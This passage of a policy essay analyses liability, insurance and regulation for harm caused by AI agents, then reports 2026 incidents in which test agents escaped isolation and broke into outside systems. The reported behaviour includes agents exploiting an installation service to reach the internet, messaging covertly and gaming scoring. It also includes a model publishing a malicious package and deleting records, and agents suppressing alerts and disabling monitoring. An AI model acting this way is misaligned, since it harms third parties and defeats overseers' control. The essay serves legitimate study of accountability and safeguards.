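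*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand. That would pay for 131,000 intrusions like the one in the hotel example, so the company is far from judgment-proof for ordinary accidents. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that only two companies other than banks had more cash at the end of June.

But Anthropic has promised much of its future money to the firms that supply its computing power. Counts of these commitments range from $441 billion, in the headline of Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, to Mowshowitz's roughly $800 billion. If the company failed, suppliers with unpaid bills would compete with accident victims for what was left.

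Anthropic's first day of trading, on 19 November 2026, gave it a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and most of Anthropic's reflects profits that investors expect in later years, which a court can't collect now. The base offering raised about $81 billion. Existing shareholders planned to sell alongside the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), so some of that money may have gone to them.

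Anthropic could sell new shares to pay damages, but a disaster serious enough to require this would probably lower the share price. The price is volatile even without a disaster. According to Fortune, it fell below the offer price within a week and was about 45% above it by 4 December.

A company's market value still matters for deterrence because its owners lose the whole value of their shares if it goes bankrupt. This gives them, and executives who hold shares, a reason to prevent harm that would far exceed the company's cash. But victims can count on receiving much less than the owners stand to lose.

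### Harm that no award could deter

Even a market value of $1.75 trillion may be too little to give a developer's owners a financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster, and a gate that costs $100 million a year would halve that chance. The gate would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year. If the owners would lose the company's entire market value in the disaster, the gate would save them an average of $87.5 million a year, which is less than it costs. If they would lose only the company's $131 billion in cash, it would save them less than $7 million a year.

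Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, illustrates this problem in the magazine Noema with the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the liable company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the system killed one million people or two million.

In the worst cases there would be no award at all, because a catastrophe might leave no working court to hear a claim, no bank to transfer the money, or no surviving claimants. Executives would have other reasons to avoid such an event, since they and their families would be among the victims, but the prospect of damages would give them no further reason. Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people who have too little money to fear a lawsuit, but prison also requires a functioning state.

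### Charging for catastrophe in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. He proposes collecting money from companies before a catastrophe happens. The same dangerous behaviour sometimes causes smaller accidents, which a company can pay for. When such an accident reaches court, Weil would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company had risked.

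Suppose a developer's agents have a tendency to seek access that nobody gave them. Each year this carries a 1% chance of a $10 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is therefore $10 million a year. To collect that amount through an accident that happens once in 100 years, a court would have to award

$10 million ÷ 1% = $1 billion

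in punitive damages, as well as $10 million in compensation. The developer would then have a reason to spend up to $10 million a year on removing the risk of catastrophe, although nobody could ever sue over the catastrophe itself.

American law would have to change for this to work. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which summarises the proposal, points out that victims must usually prove negligence and that courts can award punitive damages only within narrow limits. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, would remove the negligence requirement by treating the development of the most advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability.

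The hardest part is proof, because a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and informed people disagree enormously about it. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, while many others think it negligible. If one expert told the jury that the chance of catastrophe was one in a million and another said one in 100 million, the award could be $1 billion based on the first estimate or $10 million based on the second.

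Constitutional due process also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the award in this example is 100 times the compensation. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the court considered harm that the defendant's conduct might have caused. But that case concerned oil and gas royalties, and the possible loss was easy to describe.

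Large awards might also discourage useful products. Hay and Spier worry that sympathetic juries could grant enormous sums and discourage economic activity. A small developer couldn't pay a $1 billion award, so it would still be judgment-proof, which is the problem the award was meant to solve. The largest developers would face the full penalty and might lose customers to smaller ones.

In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also concedes that developers might eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophe. In the example, a filter that stopped agents from logging in to hotel wholesalers could prevent the $10 million accident and leave the underlying tendency in place. He would therefore set high punitive damages only where preventing the small accident would also make the catastrophe less likely. This makes sense in principle,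 but the jury would have to estimate a second quantity that nobody can measure. And if an agent came close to disaster but caused no loss, there would be no claim to attach the damages to.

Weil says most objections come from people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or that lawmakers would adopt his plan. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he answers van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who see a smaller role for the courts and regard liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives.

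### Compulsory insurance

A government can require poorer deployers to carry insurance, as most American states do for drivers. Few would buy enough voluntarily. If the firm with $300,000 insured itself for $1,000,000, 70% of the premium would cover losses it would not bear if uninsured. Even if the insurer charged less for using the approval step, the firm would pay $14,000 a year for the premium and the step together, compared with an expected loss of $6,000 if it stayed uninsured.

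When insurance is compulsory, the result again depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer can check for the approval step and set the premium accordingly, the firm adds the step. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that compulsory insurance generally improves care when insurers can observe that care.

Compulsory insurance may do harm when the premium doesn't depend on the firm's precautions. A $3,000 list of permitted websites might give the same protection as the approval step, and an uninsured firm would add it because it saves $4,500 a year. A fully insured firm no longer risks its own $300,000, so the list saves it nothing and the firm drops it. The victims would then be paid, but the intrusion would be four times as likely.

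Governments could instead require every deployer to hold a minimum amount of assets. This wouldn't weaken incentives, but it would shut out firms that could easily afford the average harm they cause but not the worst case. A small hotel supplier might gain $25,000 a year from an agent that costs $14,000, including its gate and its expected harm, but not have $1,000,000 in assets. Shavell therefore finds that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm.

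By February 2026, Weil's plan included requiring developers to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted him for a talk. This could work for moderately large risks. For the largest, insurers say they may be unable to sell the coverage that developers would be required to buy.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power faced the same problem in the 1950s. Private insurers wouldn't cover the worst reactor accidents, and companies didn't want to build reactors without that coverage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, limiting the industry's liability and promising public money above what private insurance paid. Later amendments replaced most of that promise with payments from the industry itself. The present scheme runs until 2065.

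| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the reactor that had the accident | $500 million per site |
| Second | The owners of all large reactors, wherever the accident happened | Up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments |
| Above the limit | Nobody automatically, but Congress has undertaken to consider further compensation | No set amount |

With about 95 reactors, the first two layers total just over $16 billion. In return for the limit, owners give up several legal defences after a serious accident, so their liability is close to strict. The second layer gives each owner a reason to worry about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own institute to inspect plants.

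Critics call the limit a subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay for the part of the risk above $16 billion. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely a very large accident is. If a reactor had a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the subsidy would be worth about $84,000 a year. If the chance were one in 10,000, it would be worth $8.4 million a year. Defenders can fairly reply that bankruptcy would limit most owners' liability anyway, and that victims would collect far less than $16 billion from a single failed utility.

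*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes something similar to the second layer for AI. Developers would put their own money into a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Suppose five developers each promised to pay $20 billion after a disaster caused by any of them. Victims would have $100 billion, but the developer responsible would pay only a fifth of it and so have less reason to prevent the disaster. This is the free-riding problem Holmstrom described in teams. To counter it, the other four would have to inspect that developer's work closely, which rivals may be reluctant to allow.

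The nuclear scheme's insurance also covers the firms that designed the reactor and supplied its parts. If lawmakers copied this for AI, with deployers treated like reactor owners, developers could avoid paying for flaws in their models. Reactors also operate under detailed licences, so their safety has never depended on liability alone.

### Where rules on permissions are needed

Direct rules work even when a company has little money. A regulator can forbid a firm with $300,000 from running an agent without a particular gate, and shut down the agent if the firm disobeys. Shavell cautions that regulators may not know which precautions are worthwhile, and that a firm that follows the rules may still run too many agents, as it may under a negligence rule.

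A rule requiring an approval step would often be wasteful for a hotel's purchasing agent. Some agents only draft orders, others have an automated check that works better, and compulsory insurance could address much of the problem if insurers can verify the agents' settings. The case for a rule is much stronger when the possible harm exceeds what the deployer, the developer and their insurers could pay together. An agent that can operate a power grid's controls or order the ingredients for a dangerous virus could cause harm beyond what they could pay, even if the company running it is large.

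Permissions are also easier to regulate than most of what makes a model safe. An inspector can check whether an agent has a credential for the power grid's controls, or whether a second person must confirm a change, without understanding how the model works. Regulators could bar agents from the most dangerous tools altogether, because human approval alone is a weak safeguard when people click through requests without reading them.

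Rules of this kind would also help a developer that wants to be careful. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that delaying or restricting a model for more testing could harm the company's competitive position. A limit that applies to every developer removes much of that disadvantage, at least among companies the regulator can reach.

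## The 2026 break-ins by agents under test

In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. A developer that tests its own agents is also their deployer and user, so it can set every limit on them and has no customer contract that could make someone else pay for the damage. Both companies could also afford to pay for most of the harm such a test is likely to do. If whoever pays for harm sets the strictest limits, these tests should have been among the most tightly limited agent work anywhere.

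### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those were probably impossible. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, on an isolated computer without internet access.

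About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave each other messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would reject codes obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent got its code, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

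The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system. On 20 July OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day.

METR took no payment, but its team spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the agents' records, and let OpenAI remove non-public information. It also didn't examine how OpenAI had handled earlier warnings, so most of what is known about those comes from OpenAI.

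### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. In August it found a fourth, from January. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

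In its September assessment, Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to break into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

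Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it thought the models had also been reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Mythos 5 kept saying that it was in a simulation, and in later experiments it stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was not in one.

*Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration for a test in which its model reached the internet and hacked another company. Google made a similar disclosure. In another case, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

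### Who was harmed

Hugging Face says the intruders accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI's technical report adds that its agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for several of the company's services. The agents also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used an account belonging to a customer of another service, which OpenAI doesn't name.

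The closest thing to a price for the harm came from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. He asked OpenAI for computing power worth $100 million and a full record of what the agents had done, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. By late July OpenAI had agreed to neither. The $100 million was a demand rather than an estimate of damage, and TechSpot noted that Delangue was asking for transparency and computing power instead of damages. The break-in evidently didn't ruin Hugging Face, since Fortune (2026) reported in September that the chipmaker Nvidia was buying it for $13 billion.

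A lawsuit might have been difficult anyway, since courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence.

### Which gates were missing

OpenAI deliberately ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its commercial products. This was a reasonable choice, because the test was meant to measure how well the models could hack at their best, and the filters would have made that impossible.

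The same argument doesn't apply to a monitor that raises an alarm. OpenAI had one that reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and used it on many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had also run the tests without the standard instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents get. When it added them in a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell more than a hundredfold. Both results benefit from hindsight, since OpenAI had improved the monitor and designed the experiment after studying the attack.

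That left the computers' isolation as the main barrier. They had no direct internet access, but they shared a software installation service that did. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet.

Anthropic's tests also relied mainly on isolation, but the test environment was open from the start. For testing, Anthropic had switched off the filters that come with its released models. One set of these filters would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied closely, and the automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two of them.

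### Why motive and means did not suffice

The simplest explanation is that the expected bill was small. No developer had yet paid for a break-in of this kind, and in August Axios still described the norms for reasonable AI safety practice as emerging. Monitoring also costs money. METR used about $400,000 of credits on its investigation, which covered roughly 1,300 of the agents' records and some experiments, while OpenAI's tests had launched tens of thousands of agents. If OpenAI had put the chance of a $100 million bill at 1%, a monitor that removed the risk would have been worth at most $1 million to it.

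But OpenAI also had its own systems to protect. The agents' activity knocked out an internal service on 4 July, and on 19 July agents took control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. The company bears such losses in full, even if no court holds it liable. Even a developer that didn't care about harm to others would have wanted to prevent them, so weak liability can't be the whole explanation.

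The record fits misjudgement better. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were passing messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and closed the routes it knew about. The leaders handling the incident didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

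OpenAI has an interest in this version, because an honest mistake sounds better than knowingly risking other people's systems. But it is still unflattering, because it reveals that staff could have stopped the test and decided not to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised those missed warnings.

Misjudgement matters for the thesis because a company weighs the cost of a gate against the risk it perceives. If OpenAI had put the chance of a $100 million bill at one in 10,000, the monitor would have been worth only $10,000 to it, even if it was certain to pay for any harm. Heavier liability would have given it more reason to check that estimate, which might have led someone to follow up the observations from May.

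There is less direct evidence that competition was to blame. Restarting the tests two days after taking the damaged service offline looks hasty, but a company that believed the repair had worked would do the same. OpenAI says the later safeguards caused significant expense and delays to its research, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. A developer that expected its rivals to keep going would be reluctant to accept such delays before anything had gone wrong, but none of this shows that anyone left the monitor off to save time.

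At Anthropic the immediate cause was an error. The company had decided that its models should have no internet access and told them so, but nobody noticed that the decision hadn't taken effect. TechSpot attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner. Anthropic had less control than OpenAI because another firm had built the test environment. The error was also easy to miss, since the first three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs. The January break-in went unnoticed for seven months.

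Liability can't make a company fix a fault it doesn't know about, but it can give the company a reason to check. An error had left the test's internet connection open, and someone could have discovered this by trying to load a public web page from inside the test. Anthropic could also have had a second safeguard, such as a monitor able to halt the run. It chose to rely heavily on one barrier, and OpenAI had made a similar choice.

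### California's lawsuit and the other legal responses

The first legal pressure came from state attorneys general. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced on 3 August that 15 states wanted answers from the company. The states also told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August and is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws.

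California went further, opening an investigation in September and suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. It claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that the company's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the public shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its tests poorly and misled the public about safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

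The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, repayment of money obtained improperly, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. Reaching the $100 million that Delangue asked for would take 20,000 violations by each defendant. A court might count that many if, for example, it treated every customer who saw a misleading promise as a separate violation. Otherwise, the orders and the surrender of profits are likely to matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties.

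OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that since July OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, among other steps (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support his first point, but it is only a partial defence, because a whole industry can be careless and the point doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people.

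The suit could discourage developers from looking for incidents that might later count against them. METR worried that its report might deter developers from inviting outside investigators. After its first disclosures, Anthropic searched about 481 million records for more break-ins, and a company that feared lawsuits might choose not to run such a search. But California's complaint is partly about the gap between what OpenAI knew and what it published, and a company can avoid that charge by disclosing what it finds.

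Criminal charges look unlikely. Some legal experts told Tucker that prosecutors would face an extremely high burden, because the agents acted autonomously and there is no evidence that anyone designed them to hack other networks. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who owns a tiger and doesn't lock the cage. A tiger's owner is strictly liable for harm it causes, so the comparison suggests a stricter rule than AI developers face now.

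Neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions a settlement between OpenAI and Hugging Face. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected by its incidents.

### The gates each company added

Both companies tightened their testing within weeks. The dates in the table are those on which a company acted or announced the change.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI | Blocked ExploitGym and cut off network access for research agents |
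| 23–25 July | OpenAI | Shut down the model mainly responsible and restricted access to its weights |
| By 21 August | OpenAI | Paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Required monitoring of its strongest models' reasoning in tests and training that use tools |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Told staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes |
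| 31 August | Anthropic | Added monitoring, hardened its test environments and set requirements for outside testers |
| September | Anthropic | Announced new pre-release tests for this behaviour and an investigation by METR |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns |

Virtualization Review (2026) reported the training pause, and the delay to Astra comes from Ortutay (2026), in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*.

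OpenAI added its first gates before the states wrote to it, when the agents were inside its own research systems. Self-protection is enough to explain those gates. The August changes are harder to attribute, because by then the states had demanded an end to the testing. OpenAI also had a public relations problem that was costing it millions, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). Customers probably had little direct influence, because the new gates apply mainly to research and OpenAI says the incident didn't affect their data or products. They may have had some indirect influence, since a business choosing an agent would almost certainly have seen the news.

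California sued only OpenAI, but Anthropic made many of the same changes and announced them before California had opened its investigation. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to look careful. Reputation and self-protection therefore seem to explain more of the new gates than liability does, though pressure from the states probably influenced OpenAI. Fear of future lawsuits may also have contributed at both companies, since a developer that expects to be sued would want to show that it had acted quickly.

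The new safeguards may not work. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch behaviour like that in its incidents, but that another new monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, which California notes in its complaint. If the state wins the orders it wants, a judge will have to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough, and the company will no longer be free to relax them when public attention moves on.
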